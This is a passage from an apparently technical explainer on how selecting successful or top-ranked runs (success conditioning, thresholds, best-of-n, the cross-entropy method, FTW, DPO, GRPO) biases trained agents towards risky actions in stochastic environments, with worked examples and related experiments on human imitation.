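3. *Consistent target.* After each step, the requested return falls by exactly the reward just received, as in the Decision Transformer.

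Under these assumptions,

average requested return − average return achieved ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

In a fully deterministic environment, ε is 0 and the agent gets exactly the return developers request. If they request the best policy's return, and some past runs achieved it, the agent is optimal.

In the proof, the H² factor arises because an H-step run has H opportunities for something unexpected, and each can reduce the return by up to H points. The 1/α factor arises because keeping only the runs that earned the requested return raises the proportion that were lucky. If chance interferes in 1 per cent of runs and only 2 per cent earn the requested return, up to half of the runs that earned it may have done so by chance.

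In a ten-step task where half of past runs earned the requested return, the shortfall is at most 0.4 points out of 10 if one action in 1,000 has an unexpected result, and at most 4 points if one in 100 does. If more than one in 40 does, the bound exceeds 10 points and guarantees nothing. If only one past run in 20 earned the requested return, the guarantee disappears when about one action in 220 has an unexpected result.

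Chance therefore matters in proportion to how rare the requested return is. In the example with a sure 1 − ε against a gamble, α, the chance of a return of 1 under the behaviour policy, is ε/2, so ε/α is 2 however small ε is. With ε at 0.01, the environment is much closer to deterministic than before, but an agent asked for a return of 1 still turns down a sure 0.99 for a 1 per cent chance of 1. Raising the target usually makes matters worse, because fewer runs reach it and luck can explain a larger share of those that do.

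The bound covers the worst case, so an agent can do well even where the bound guarantees little. In the bug-fixing example, the bound allows a shortfall of 0.84 from a requested return of 1, but the actual shortfall after one round is 0.28. The theorem also compares the agent's return with the requested return rather than the old policy's return, so an agent that misses its target by a wide margin may still have improved a great deal.

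Return coverage can be hard to satisfy even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task in which the behaviour policy rarely takes the most rewarding actions. If the task has H steps, it takes around 10^(H/2) runs to get one example of any target return that would steer the agent towards the better first move. For a 20-step task, that is 10 billion runs. They found a similar problem in a simulation where a region of negative rewards surrounds the goal. Their data came from a random walk that almost never finished with a positive return, and the return-conditioned agents never learned to earn one. A second theorem also multiplies the model's training error by 1/α, so mistakes from limited data have a larger effect when the target is rare.

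Repeating the training doesn't remove the need for near-deterministic dynamics. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent trained over many rounds to follow every possible request ends up near-optimal if the environment is close to deterministic and either extra conditions hold or the agent mixes some random actions into each new policy. Near some stochastic environments, a tiny change in the transition probabilities can cause a sudden jump in how often the agent achieves its goals. This is a worry for developers who tune a target in a simulator and then deploy the agent somewhere slightly different.

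### When a threshold beats faithful labels

Developers can still use thresholds. Coin labels protect the average return, but the agent learns slowly from them because they keep many mediocre runs. In the pair of gambles, the agent takes the safe action 56 per cent of the time after one round with coin labels, compared with 91 per cent with a threshold of 5.

Russo gives an exact formula for the trade-off. In any situation, compare the gain in average return from using the threshold-trained policy for one action with the gain from using the policy trained on coin labels:

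gain with threshold / gain with coin labels = √(Ĩ / I) × Corr(Q, Q̃)

Q is an action's average return on a scale from 0 to 1, and Q̃ is its chance of passing the threshold. I is the action-influence under the coin labels, and Ĩ is the action-influence under the threshold. The square root measures discrimination. It is large when, relative to their means, pass rates differ more between actions than average returns do. The correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures alignment, or how well pass rates track average returns across the actions the behaviour policy takes.

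When the choice is between the sure 0.9 and the gamble, I is 0.64. A threshold of 0.9 gives pass rates of 1 and 0.1, so Ĩ is 0.67 and the correlation is 1. The ratio is 1.02, so the gain rises slightly, from 0.32 to 0.327. A threshold of 1 gives pass rates of 0 and 0.1. This raises Ĩ to 1, but the correlation is now −1, so the ratio is −1.25 and the gain of 0.32 becomes a loss of 0.4. When the correlation is negative, sharper discrimination between the actions makes the loss larger.

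Russo's larger illustration has 100 slot machines, which the behaviour policy plays equally often. One machine pays an average of 0.9 and rarely strays far from it (its payouts follow a Beta(18, 2) distribution). The other 99 average 0.5, but their payouts cluster near 0 and 1. Russo varies their shapes, with both parameters of each Beta distribution equal and between 0.3 and 0.7. Setting them all to 0.5 makes the effect easy to calculate:

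| Runs kept | Plays of the best machine after one round | After five rounds | Average return after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin labels | 1.8% | 16% | 0.56 |
| Payout above 0.8 | 3.0% | 75% | 0.80 |
| Payout above 0.97 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.50 |
| Payout above 0.99 | 0.2% | Almost none | 0.50 |

The coin keeps about half of an ordinary machine's plays. A threshold of 0.8 keeps only 30 per cent of an ordinary machine's plays but 92 per cent of the best machine's, so it finds the best machine much faster. Near 0.97 the advantage disappears, because the ordinary machines pay out almost exactly 1 often enough to match the best machine's pass rate. Above that, the filter favours machines with more variable payouts, and the policy gets worse. The average falls only from 0.504 to 0.50 because the behaviour policy seldom played the best machine. The larger problem is that the agent never finds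 a machine that pays 0.9.

With the varied shapes, Russo again finds that moderate-to-high thresholds substantially outperform faithful labels and that extreme ones reduce the average return. The example is deliberately favourable to thresholds, since the best machine is also one of the most consistent. If the best machine paid 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, even a threshold of 0.99 would select it.

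### Checking a threshold before using it

Russo's proof also contains a simple test. For a single choice, one round of filtering changes the average return by

Cov(Q, Q̃) / Ṽ

where Ṽ is the share of all runs that pass, and the covariance weights each action by how often the behaviour policy takes it. If actions with higher average returns also tend to pass more often, the first round helps. If they tend to pass less often, it does harm.

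Training an agent on only its top-scoring runs can raise its average score in the first round and then lower it over later rounds. Suppose an agent writes reports that a grader scores from 0 to 10, and developers keep only those that score 10. A careful method scores 9 or 10 with equal chance, for an average of 9.5. A bold method scores 10 six times in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 6. The agent also sometimes submits a blank page, which scores 0. If it starts with equal shares of all three, its average is 5.2. One round eliminates the blank pages and raises the average to 7.6, so developers who checked only that round would approve the filter. But the bold method's share grows every round because it scores 10 more often than the careful method, and by the tenth round the average has fallen to 6.5.

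Repeated filtering therefore moves the agent towards the action with the highest average return if that action also has the highest pass rate, even when many lucky runs enter the training set. If a worse action passes more often, the agent learns to gamble or, when the threshold is low, to play too safe. Developers can estimate each action's average return and pass rate if they record every run's score before discarding the failures. For language model agents, they would first have to group similar actions, since two runs seldom contain exactly the same text.

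In the report-writing example, lowering the pass mark from 10 to 9 solves the problem. The careful method then passes every time, and the bold one still passes six times in ten. After ten rounds, the average score is 9.48 instead of 6.5.

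## Keeping the best-ranked runs

To set a threshold, developers have to know in advance what a good score is. They don't need to know this if they rank the runs and keep either a top fraction of the whole batch or the best of n attempts at each task. However, a ranking doesn't reflect how far apart the scores are.

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action that always scores 0.6 and a gamble that scores 1 three times in ten and 0 otherwise. The gamble averages 0.3, so a risk-neutral agent would take the safe action. The behaviour policy tries each equally often, for an average of 0.45, and the developers keep the best of every eight runs. Each run has a 15 per cent chance of being a winning gamble, so the chance that a group of eight includes at least one is

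1 − 0.85⁸ ≈ 0.73

A winning gamble outranks every safe run, so about 73 per cent of the kept runs are winning gambles. Almost all the others are safe runs. An agent that imitates this mixture averages 0.38, which is worse than before training.

If the developers instead keep every run and weight it by its score, the safe runs carry twice the total weight of the gambles. The agent then takes the safe action two-thirds of the time, and its average score rises to 0.50.

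The damage depends on how selective the rule is. For the last column of this table, the developers repeat the selection with fresh runs from the newest policy:

| Rule | Gambles among the kept runs | Average after one round | Eventual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 40% | 0.48 | Always safe |
| Best of 4 | 49% | 0.45 | Gambles 45% of the time |
| Best of 8 | 73% | 0.38 | Always gambles |
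| Top 40% of all runs | 38% | 0.49 | Always safe |
| Top 25% of all runs | 60% | 0.42 | Always gambles |
| Top 10% of all runs | 100% | 0.30 | Always gambles |
| All runs, weighted by score | 33% | 0.50 | Always safe |

Keeping the better of two runs reduces gambling, because a gamble usually scores 0 and loses to a safe run. In a larger group, a single winning gamble is enough to beat every safe run, and the chance of a win rises with the number of runs. With groups of seven or more, repeated selection ends in constant gambling. Keeping a top fraction of runs teaches the agent to gamble if that fraction is below 30 per cent, the gamble's chance of winning. Chen and colleagues used the three fractions in the table for percentile behaviour cloning, and two of them would teach this agent to gamble.

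The size of the prize doesn't affect which runs the rule keeps. The rule would keep the same runs if the winning gamble scored 0.61 or 10 instead of 1, even though the gamble would average only 0.18 in the first case and would be the right choice in the second.

None of this applies if the same output always earns the same score, as it does when Dong and colleagues rank responses with a reward model.

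### The cross-entropy method

Selection by rank is much older than language model agents. Reuven Rubinstein developed the *cross-entropy method* to simulate rare events, and researchers extended it to optimisation by treating an excellent solution as a rare event. A program draws candidate solutions from a probability distribution, scores them, keeps perhaps the best tenth, refits the distribution to those, and repeats. If the candidates are runs and the distribution is a policy, this is filtered behaviour cloning that keeps the top fraction of runs.

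The early convergence proofs assumed that a candidate always receives the same score. In an analysis dating from 2006, Dambreville (2018, *Cross-Entropy method*) showed that when scores vary, the method can settle on the action with the lower average score. In the example, one action always earns 1, and the other earns 2 or −2 with equal chance. The method draws 100 samples, about half of each action, and keeps the best ten. About 25 samples earn 2, so winning gambles fill all ten places. The method settles on the gamble after one round, and the average score falls from 0.5 to 0.

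In Dambreville's other example, the luck comes from the situation instead of the action. A coin flip determines whether the agent starts in a poor situation, worth 0, or a rich one, worth 2, and a good action adds 1 in either. Even the worst run from the rich situation outscores the best run from the poor one, so the top tenth contains only rich starts. The agent learns the good action for the rich situation but keeps choosing at random in the poor one. Its average score levels off at 1.75, although 2 is possible. Ranking runs only against others from the same situation would solve this, but Dambreville notes that this is often impossible because there are too many situations.

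These examples are extreme, so Dambreville also compared methods on 1,000 randomly generated problems. Each had 100 actions and 100 states of the world, with a random payoff between 0 and 1 for every combination. The program could not see the state before choosing an action. Keeping the top tenth of samples reached 93.9 per cent of the best possible average payoff, while weighting every sample by its payoff reached 99.1 per cent. Picking an action at random would earn roughly 86 per cent, so top-tenth selection closed a little over half the gap between random choice and the best action, and weighting closed more than nine tenths. Top-tenth selection still helped because the actions in these problems all had similar spreads, so a higher average usually meant more high scores.

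### Optimising a quantile

Goschin, Littman and Ackley (2011), in *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*, worked out what selection by rank optimises. They studied evolutionary algorithms, which copy high-scoring candidates into the next generation, and assumed an unlimited population. If candidates reproduce in proportion to their scores, each generation changes a candidate's share of the population to

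new share = old share × candidate's average score / population's average score

This is Russo's formula for success conditioning with averages in place of success rates, and the candidate with the highest average eventually takes over. If only the top fraction θ reproduces, the update becomes

new share = old share × P(candidate scores above the cut-off) / θ

The formula matches the one for a fixed threshold, except that the cut-off moves. Goschin and colleagues prove that the cut-off rises every generation until the candidate with the highest *quantile* dominates. A candidate's quantile here is the score it reaches or exceeds with probability θ. If θ is one half, this is the median. If θ is one tenth, it is the score the candidate reaches or exceeds one time in ten, and its scores the other nine times make no difference.

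Because the cut-off rises, a top-fraction rule can help at first and later do harm, as the fixed pass mark did in the report-writing example. Suppose 80 per cent of an agent's runs are blank and score 0, and the agent splits the rest equally between the sure 0.6 and the 30 per cent chance of 1. If developers keep the top quarter of runs each round, the agent's average score rises from 0.09 to 0.54 in two rounds, but by the twelfth round the agent always gambles and averages 0.30.

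Goschin and colleagues tested the theory on a dice game called Die4. The player rolls a six-sided die as often as they like and adds up the points, but a 4 ends the game with a score of zero. A strategy is a target: stop on reaching it. At 17 points, one more roll adds 17/6 points on average and loses 17/6, so targets of 17 and 18 share the highest average. Other rules prefer other targets:

| What selection favours | Best target | Chance of a score above zero | Average score |
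|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average (proportional to score) | 17 or 18 | 38% for a target of 17 | 7.0 |
| Highest median (top half) | 11 | 52% | 6.5 |
| Highest score reached one time in ten (top tenth) | 42 | 10% | About 4.5 |

Keeping the top half of the runs produces a strategy that is slightly too cautious, while keeping only the top tenth produces one that scores zero in nine games out of ten.

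The simulations agreed with the theory. With 100 players and a choice of three targets (10, 16 and 22), top-tenth selection settled on 22 in every repetition, top-half selection settled on 10, and selection in proportion to score strongly favoured 16. A strict filter also needs more data. With 64 possible targets, top-half selection found its predicted target with 200 players, but top-tenth selection needed more than 1,000 to find its own, which was still the wrong target.

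Repeatedly choosing the better of two runs may not settle on a single target. In Die4, a target of 16 usually beats 10, 10 usually beats 22, and 22 narrowly beats 16, as in rock-paper-scissors. The population kept cycling under repeated pairwise contests.

Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) showed the same for the cross-entropy method itself in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*. When scores are noisy, refitting to a top percentage of samples optimises a quantile. Their alternative, Proportional CE, optimises the average. On variants of established noisy test problems, it could replace the original method and improve the solutions.

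Rank selection still finds the best action when every action's score is its average plus noise from the same distribution, because the action with the highest average then also has the highest median and the highest quantile at every other level. It misleads when some actions are much more variable than others, as they usually are when an agent can choose between careful work and a shortcut.

### Copying someone who did better

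Economists have studied the same problem in people who learn by watching each other. *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (Schlag 1996; journal version 1998) models a group of people who repeatedly choose among slot machines with unknown odds. After each round, everyone sees one other person's choice and winnings, then decides whether to switch, with no memory of earlier rounds. Schlag looked for switching rules that never lower the expected payoff, whatever the odds.

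The best such rule is to copy a person who did better with a probability proportional to how much better they did, and never to copy a person who did worse. If x is your payoff and y is theirs, the probability of switching is

(y − x) / (ω − α) when y > x, and 0 otherwise

where α and ω are the lowest and highest payoffs possible.

The alternative is to always copy anyone who did better. Suppose one machine always pays 0.9, while the other pays 1 six times in ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.6. When a safe player and a gambler observe each other, the gambler has done better 60 per cent of the time, so the safe player switches that often and the gambler switches only 40 per cent of the time. Gambling therefore spreads through the group even though it pays a third less on average.

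Under Schlag's rule, a safe player who meets a winning gambler has earned 0.1 less and switches one time in ten, so these switches occur in 6 per cent of all meetings. A gambler who loses has earned 0.9 less than the safe player and switches nine times in ten, which happens in 36 per cent of all meetings. The difference, 30 percentage points, equals the difference between the two average payoffs. Schlag proves that the net rate of switching between any two actions has to be proportional to the difference in their payoffs, because otherwise the rule will lower the average payoff under some set of odds. People see only single payoffs, and only a proportional rule turns those into a correct comparison of averages.

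In a large group, Schlag's rule moves each action's share in the same direction as weighting runs by score, but more slowly when the lowest possible payoff is zero. With the sure 0.6 and the 30 per cent chance of 1, one round of Schlag's rule raises the share of safe players from 50 to 57.5 per cent, while score weighting raises it to 67 per cent. Schlag's rule also needs limits on the possible payoffs, and a very wide range makes everyone reluctant to switch.

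### Experiments with people and rankings

People seem to copy the best-ranked performer, even when luck put that person first. In *Imitation and Luck*, Offerman and Schotter (2007) ran two experiments in which participants could see how others had handled a risky decision before facing it themselves. The others were ranked by success, which depended partly on luck. In the first experiment, participants mostly looked at and copied lucky risk-takers, although they could have used other people's results to work out a good answer.

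The second experiment used a takeover game, in which a player bids for a company without knowing its value. In one version people tend to bid too much, and in the other too little. Copying successful bidders led people to take more risk in both versions, which made the overbidding worse but reduced the underbidding. *Imitation and luck* (2009), the published version of the paper, reports that copying the best was not the optimal strategy in any of the tasks.

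In *Copy Trading* (2018), Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer studied online platforms where investors can automatically copy another user's trades. They gave 176 participants in Heidelberg a choice of four artificial assets, each starting at a price of 100 and lasting up to 40 periods. Asset A's price never changed. In each period, the riskiest asset, D, had a 4 per cent chance of crashing to 50 for good, and otherwise rose by 10 per cent or fell by 3 per cent with equal chance. D was worth about 118 on average if held to the end, against about 126 for the less risky asset C, so only a risk-seeking investor should prefer D. Participants knew the odds and could simulate the assets as often as they liked.

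Everyone invested twice. Before the second investment, 80 people received no new information, 48 saw a ranking of the first group's choices and profits, and another 48 saw the ranking and could also copy anyone on it. Without the ranking, 32.5 per cent chose D, compared with 47.9 per cent of those who saw the ranking but couldn't copy. Of those who could copy, 65 per cent either chose D or copied someone who had chosen it before. An earlier test of attitudes to risk had predicted that only one of those 48 would want D.

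Of the 17 people who copied, 12 picked the person at the top of the ranking, and 15 picked someone who had held D. More risk-averse people were more likely to copy. The 2020 journal version also reports that the ranking increased risk-taking and that the option to copy increased it further.

The group that could copy nevertheless earned the most on average. The top-ranked investor had switched to the fairly safe asset B for the second investment and done well with it, and 12 copiers benefited. Apesteguia and colleagues treat this as luck and judge the decisions by the odds people faced when they made them. An agent trained on the winning runs would have held D instead, because it would have copied the winners' past choices rather than the investor's new one.

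Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, ran tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. Fewer than 10 per cent of participants in the most competitive version followed that strategy in the first rounds. Risk-taking fell when the experimenters stopped showing winners' decisions and when they reduced the number of contestants. Van Tilburg and Mahadevan (2019), in *When Imitating Successful Others Fails*, illustrate why the number of contestants matters. Suppose people choose six times between a sure $1.10 and a 50 per cent chance of $2. Always playing safe earns $6.60, while always gambling averages $6 but occasionally earns $12. In a group of 100, the top earner has very probably gambled more than average. In an experiment with 96 participants, people who saw a successful example took more risks and earned less. In two larger experiments, with 208 and 381 participants,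 people who could choose whom to look at mostly chose the most successful.

Human participants could usually look at the losers too. In *Copy Trading*, more than half of the people who saw the ranking without a copy option scrolled down to the five worst results, yet as a group they still took more risk. Their behaviour reflects what draws their attention and how they feel about winners, whereas a filtered training set changes an agent's behaviour without either.

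### Measuring the bias towards risk

In *Follow the Winners*, De Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026) adapt the cross-entropy method to language model agents and calculate how far several training methods depart from risk neutrality. Their algorithm, FTW, keeps a store of recent runs, repeatedly draws small batches of C runs from it, and trains the agent to imitate the best K of each batch. They designed it for agents in live services and security test environments, where developers cannot easily return to the same starting state to collect the repeated runs that GRPO needs. FTW can compare runs from different starting states.

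The analysis starts from *control as inference*, a framework that treats choosing actions as a problem in probability. In this framework, each run may be labeled "optimal", with a probability that grows exponentially with the run's return. The new policy is the old one conditioned on that label. This is the same as success conditioning, except that in success conditioning the probability of the label depends on the return itself, not on its exponential.

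De Vries and colleagues measure the effect on risk using the *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed return that a method would treat as equal to an uncertain one. The *risk offset* is the certainty equivalent minus the average return. It is zero for a risk-neutral method, positive for one that overvalues an uncertain action, and negative for one that undervalues it.

In the earlier choice between a sure 5 points and a one-in-ten chance of 40, exponential weights gave the risky action an average weight of 6.36, with returns measured in tens of points. A sure return would have to be 18.5 points to get the same weight. The risky action averages only 4 points, and the difference of 14.5 points is its risk offset.

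For an action whose returns follow a normal distribution with average μ and standard deviation σ, the offsets are:

| Training method | Risk offset |
|---|---|
| Exponential weights | σ² / 2 |
| DPO | (μ − μ₀) × (σ₀ / √(σ₀² + σ²) − 1) |
| FTW, best K of C | About (μ − t) × (sσ₀ / √(s²σ₀² + σ²) − 1) |
| GRPO, return minus group average | 0 |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of outputs, making the preferred output in each pair more likely relative to the other. μ₀ and σ₀ are the average and standard deviation of the scores of all the runs in the store. For FTW, t is the score a run typically has to beat to earn a place, and s is how much that score varies from batch to batch, as a multiple of σ₀.

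With exponential weights, the offset grows without limit as an action becomes more variable, so enough noise can make any action look attractive. Ranking limits this effect because a very lucky run can only win its comparison, and the margin makes no difference. As noise increases, an action's certainty equivalent moves towards μ₀ under DPO and towards t under FTW, but never past it.

Suppose the stored runs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A steady action always returns 0.5, and a noisy one averages 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Exponential weighting assigns the noisy action a value of 2 and so selects it, while DPO assigns it 0 and selects the steady action. If FTW keeps the best of eight runs, a run typically has to return more than 1.35 to be kept, and the noisy action's value under the formula is about 0.95, again higher than the steady action's. If FTW keeps the best of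 two, it has the same offset as DPO and would select the steady action.

De Vries and colleagues describe DPO and FTW as risk-seeking within bounds, but their formulas also allow the opposite error. If the noisy action averages 1 instead of 0, its value under DPO is only 0.45, which still ranks it below the steady 0.5. Noise moves the outcome of a comparison closer to 50–50, so it makes bad actions look better and good ones look worse. Stricter selection raises t, so more actions fall below it and gain from being noisy.

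The proof of the zero for GRPO covers only a simplified update, which subtracts the group's average return from each run's return. DeepSeek's original method also divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a very large group, the standard deviation is nearly constant, so dividing by it changes only the size of the update. In a small group, the division can change which action the update favours. With two runs, the winner gets the same positive number and the loser the same negative number however far apart their returns are, so only the ranking matters. An agent choosing between a sure 0.9 and a 60 per cent chance of 1 would then learn to gamble, just like the people who copy anyone who did better. With groups of 16, the usual size in DeepSeek-R1, the average update favours the safe action in this example. With yes-or-no rewards, the division does not cause this problem, because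 it changes only how much weight each task receives.

### Noise that training can reduce

De Vries and colleagues tested the predictions on a choice between a good action that averages 10 and a trap that averages 0 but varies far more. As they increased the trap's variance, exponential weighting was the fastest to settle on the trap. DPO shifted away from the good action sooner than FTW, and both ended up choosing at random. GRPO stayed with the good action, but only if the researchers reduced the learning rate as the variance grew, because huge returns otherwise made its updates unstable.

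Comparing runs in pairs would produce random choice, because a sufficiently noisy trap scores above 10 about half the time. Larger groups are worse. If an agent tries both actions equally often and developers keep the best of every eight runs, about 90 per cent of the kept runs will be lucky runs from the trap.

Ranking did better in a second test, where returns had heavy tails, meaning extremely large values were much more common than under a normal distribution. GRPO's updates became unstable and it failed to find the best action, while DPO and FTW remained stable. Developers who switch from ranks to raw scores therefore lose some protection against freak results, including grading errors.

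There is also a case for some risk-seeking during training. When an agent tries an unfamiliar tool, its results may vary because it has not yet learned to use the tool well. De Vries and colleagues argue that the offset then encourages useful exploration, because the agent keeps trying actions whose value is uncertain, and the uncertainty shrinks as it learns. (Variety is also useful, for a different reason, when an agent can easily retry and keep its best result.) But if the variation comes from the environment, like the roll of a die, more experience will not reduce it. The offset then remains, and the agent settles on an action with a lower average return. De Vries and colleagues accept this limit and consider FTW and DPO less suitable where much of the noise is irreducible. Ranking the returns does not show which kind of noise produced a lucky run, so developers have to find out another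 way, for instance by repeating the same action many times.

FTW performed well on two language model tasks. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares, the agent learned about as fast as with GRPO or PPO when FTW kept the best one or two of every five runs. On Search-R1, where a model answers questions using a search tool, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with FTW answered 35.5 per cent of more than 50,000 test questions correctly. Published results for the same model were 33.6 per cent with GRPO and 32.5 per cent with PPO. De Vries and colleagues say that FTW matched these methods here but do not claim that it beat them.

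Neither task gives an agent much reason to gamble, because Sokoban's rules are deterministic and the reward in both tasks depends only on whether the agent succeeds, apart from a small penalty for badly formatted output. The results show that selecting runs by rank can train a capable agent, but the evidence about risk comes from the simpler tests.

Lenient selection did have a weakness in Sokoban. When FTW kept the best three of every five runs, the success rate peaked at around 40 per cent and then collapsed. If 40 per cent of stored runs succeed, about two batches in three contain fewer than three successes, so failed runs fill the remaining places and the agent imitates them too. More than a third of the kept runs would be failures. As the success rate falls, the agent imitates more failures, which lowers the success rate further. De Vries and colleagues expect larger batches and a larger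 store to reduce the problem but slow learning. A simpler precaution, when runs either succeed or fail, is to leave a place empty if no successful run can fill it.

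## Luck in runs of many steps, and methods that correct for it

In the one-choice examples so far, chance affects the result once, after the agent's only decision. Most agents make a series of decisions and see what happens after each one, so chance also affects what happens between decisions. A kept run then records both the agent's actions and lucky events in the environment, and the agent can repeat only the actions.

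Suppose an agent takes a shortcut that works 10 per cent of the time. The run always succeeds if the shortcut works, but only 5 per cent of the time if it fails and the agent has to recover. In 1,000 attempts, the shortcut works 100 times, giving 100 successful runs, and fails 900 times, giving another 45. The developers keep these 145 runs. The shortcut failed in only 31 per cent of them, compared with 90 per cent of all attempts.

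### Two ways to count situations

Russo warns against confusing two versions of *state occupancy*, the average number of times a run visits a situation. One is measured over the behaviour policy's successful runs, and the other over the runs produced when the success-conditioned policy acts in the environment. The two are equal in a deterministic environment but can differ in a stochastic one, because selecting successful runs favours situations reached through good luck.

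The selection follows a simple rule. If V(s) is the behaviour policy's chance of success from situation s, and ρ is its overall success rate, then

visits in successful runs = visits in all runs × V(s) / ρ

For the broken shortcut this gives 0.9 × 0.05 / 0.145 = 0.31, as before. The worse a situation is, the more thoroughly the filter removes it from the training set.

The kept runs misrepresent how often the shortcut breaks, but this does not harm a perfect copy of the success-conditioned policy. Suppose that after a break the agent pushes on half the time and turns back half the time. Pushing on works one time in 100 and turning back works nine times in 100, so the agent turned back in nine in ten of the kept recoveries. An agent that copies this exactly raises its overall success rate from 14.5 to 17.4 per cent, and the guarantee holds.

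The mismatch matters when the copy is imperfect. Russo's bound on the resulting error in the success rate, √(M × Δ / 2), depends on how far the imitation loss exceeds its minimum (Δ) and on

M = the largest value of (visits by the success-conditioned policy) / (visits in successful runs)

over all situations. (Russo's main text prints this fraction upside down, but the proof uses the version given here.) In the example, M is 0.9 / 0.31 = 2.9. With Δ at 0.02, the success rate could be 17 percentage points below its target, compared with ten in a deterministic environment. That is nearly the whole 17.4 per cent. The bound is loose here, since the agent has nothing to decide when the shortcut holds and would keep those ten points whatever it had learned.

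### Missing examples of recovery

Supervised training weights each mistake by how often the situation where it occurs appears in the training set. In the example, a mistake in recovery matters about three times as much in use as in the training loss, so a model can fit the kept runs well and still recover badly.

There may also be no recoveries to learn from. Each attempt has a 4.5 per cent chance of being a successful recovery, so 20 attempts have a 40 per cent chance of including none. The WEFT system described earlier joins only successful attempts into a run, so its runs never show an agent dealing with the consequences of a failed task.

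The examples are scarcest when the agent most needs them. If the agent learned to recover half the time, the shortcut would break in 82 per cent of kept runs, close to the true rate of 90 per cent.

Poor recovery can also turn a good choice into a bad one. Suppose a strong teacher model recovers from half of its failed shortcuts, so its runs with the shortcut succeed 55 per cent of the time, while its runs on a slower route succeed 40 per cent of the time. The filter correctly favours the shortcut for the teacher. But a small student that copies the choice without learning to recover succeeds only 10 per cent of the time on the shortcut. It would do better on the slower route if it could follow that route as well as the teacher does. The student can therefore learn a bad risk from accurate yes-or-no labels, because it copied the teacher incompletely and not because the filter selected the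 wrong runs.

### Models that expect good luck

So far the agent has learned only which actions to take. Some agents also learn to predict how the environment will respond, and use the predictions to plan. If they learn this from kept runs, their predictions are too optimistic. By Bayes' rule, the chance of reaching situation s′ after an action, given that the run succeeded, is

P(s′ | s, a, success) = P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) / Q(s, a)

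where Q(s, a) is the chance of success after taking action a in situation s. The shortcut really holds 10 per cent of the time. In kept runs it holds 0.1 × 1 / 0.145 = 69 per cent of the time, and a model trained to predict what comes next would learn the second figure. More data would only make it more confident in the wrong number.

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a small driving problem. The agent's car follows another along a straight road. Half the time, the leading car brakes hard at the last possible moment, stops just before the 70-metre mark, and then continues. Otherwise it accelerates to its maximum speed. A fast run scores well if the leading car accelerates and badly if it brakes, so a data set of the best fast runs would contain hardly any in which the leading car brakes.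 A planner trained on those runs would expect a clear road. Villaflor and colleagues call this optimism bias dangerous.

The same thing could happen to a language model agent trained on the entire text of successful runs, including the tool outputs. It would learn to predict that commands will work. ActICL computes the loss only on the tokens that the model wrote, which removes this direct source of optimism but doesn't supply the missing examples of recovery from failure.

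### Which outcomes an agent can reach reliably

Paster and colleagues give an exact condition for when imitation avoids relying on luck. Take some outcome z of a run, such as a particular return, and train a policy on unlimited data to act as the behaviour policy did in the runs that ended in z. Their Theorem 2.1 states that this policy achieves z every time if and only if, at every step,

P(next situation | history, action) = P(next situation | history, action, the run ends in z)

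In words, knowing how the run ended must add nothing to our knowledge of what the environment did. The proof uses the fact that the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and the environment's responses. Training reproduces the choices found in runs that ended in z. If the responses in those runs are also typical of the environment, the agent's new runs have the same distribution as the selected ones, so they also end in z.

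The shortcut fails the test because it holds 10 per cent of the time overall but 69 per cent in successful runs. Every deterministic environment passes because the current situation and the action fully determine the next situation.

In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) gave a small counterexample to an earlier version of the theorem. An agent chooses 0 or 1 at each of two steps, and all four combinations are equally common in the data. Here z means making the same choice at both steps. The environment is deterministic, so the condition holds. But an agent that sees only its current situation cannot remember its first choice, so it picks each option half the time at both steps and misses z in half its runs. The corrected theorem requires a policy that sees the whole history, as a transformer usually does. Paster and colleagues report that policies without memory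 still work well in practice.

The theorem is mainly useful for helping developers choose requests that a policy can carry out. One such request is "behave like the runs that took the shortcut", which, unlike "succeed", doesn't specify whether the shortcut worked.

### When one agent learns many goals

When an agent has a single goal and a yes-or-no label, repeating the training on fresh runs steadily improves it. Upside-down reinforcement learning often uses a broader method, in which the agent receives a command to reach some goal in a given number of steps. The developers relabel each run with the goal it actually reached. The agent can then learn from every run, which is attractive when successes are rare.

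*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) shows that this recipe can get stuck below the best policy, however many rounds it runs. Its example has two goals and two actions. Each action reaches its own goal with probability α and the other goal otherwise. Each command names one of the goals, and the agent receives each command half the time. The best policy always takes the action that matches the command, and succeeds with probability α.

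Suppose α is 0.6 and the agent already follows the best policy. Averaged over both commands, it takes each action half the time. Of the runs that end at the first goal, 60 per cent used the matching action and 40 per cent used the other one and missed their own target. After relabelling, all of them count as good examples. The new policy therefore takes the matching action only 60 per cent of the time, and its success rate drops from 0.60 to 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Every later round gives the same result, so the success rate stays at 0.52.

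| Chance that an action reaches its own goal | Success rate after training | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 99% | 98% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

"Diverge" in the title means that the policy settles on the wrong behaviour. The problem disappears without relabelling, when the developers keep only runs that reached the goal the agent was aiming for. An agent that starts by choosing at random then takes the matching action 60 per cent of the time after one round, 69 per cent after two and 88 per cent after five, approaching 100 per cent with more rounds.

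The cause is the averaging across goals that Eysenbach and colleagues identified. Relabelling blends the agent's separate policies for each goal, and the filter improves only on the blend. In a deterministic version of the two-goal example, a wrong action never reaches the goal, so the filter removes it completely and the averaging does no lasting damage. With noise, wrong actions sometimes reach the goal, and the filter keeps them when they do.

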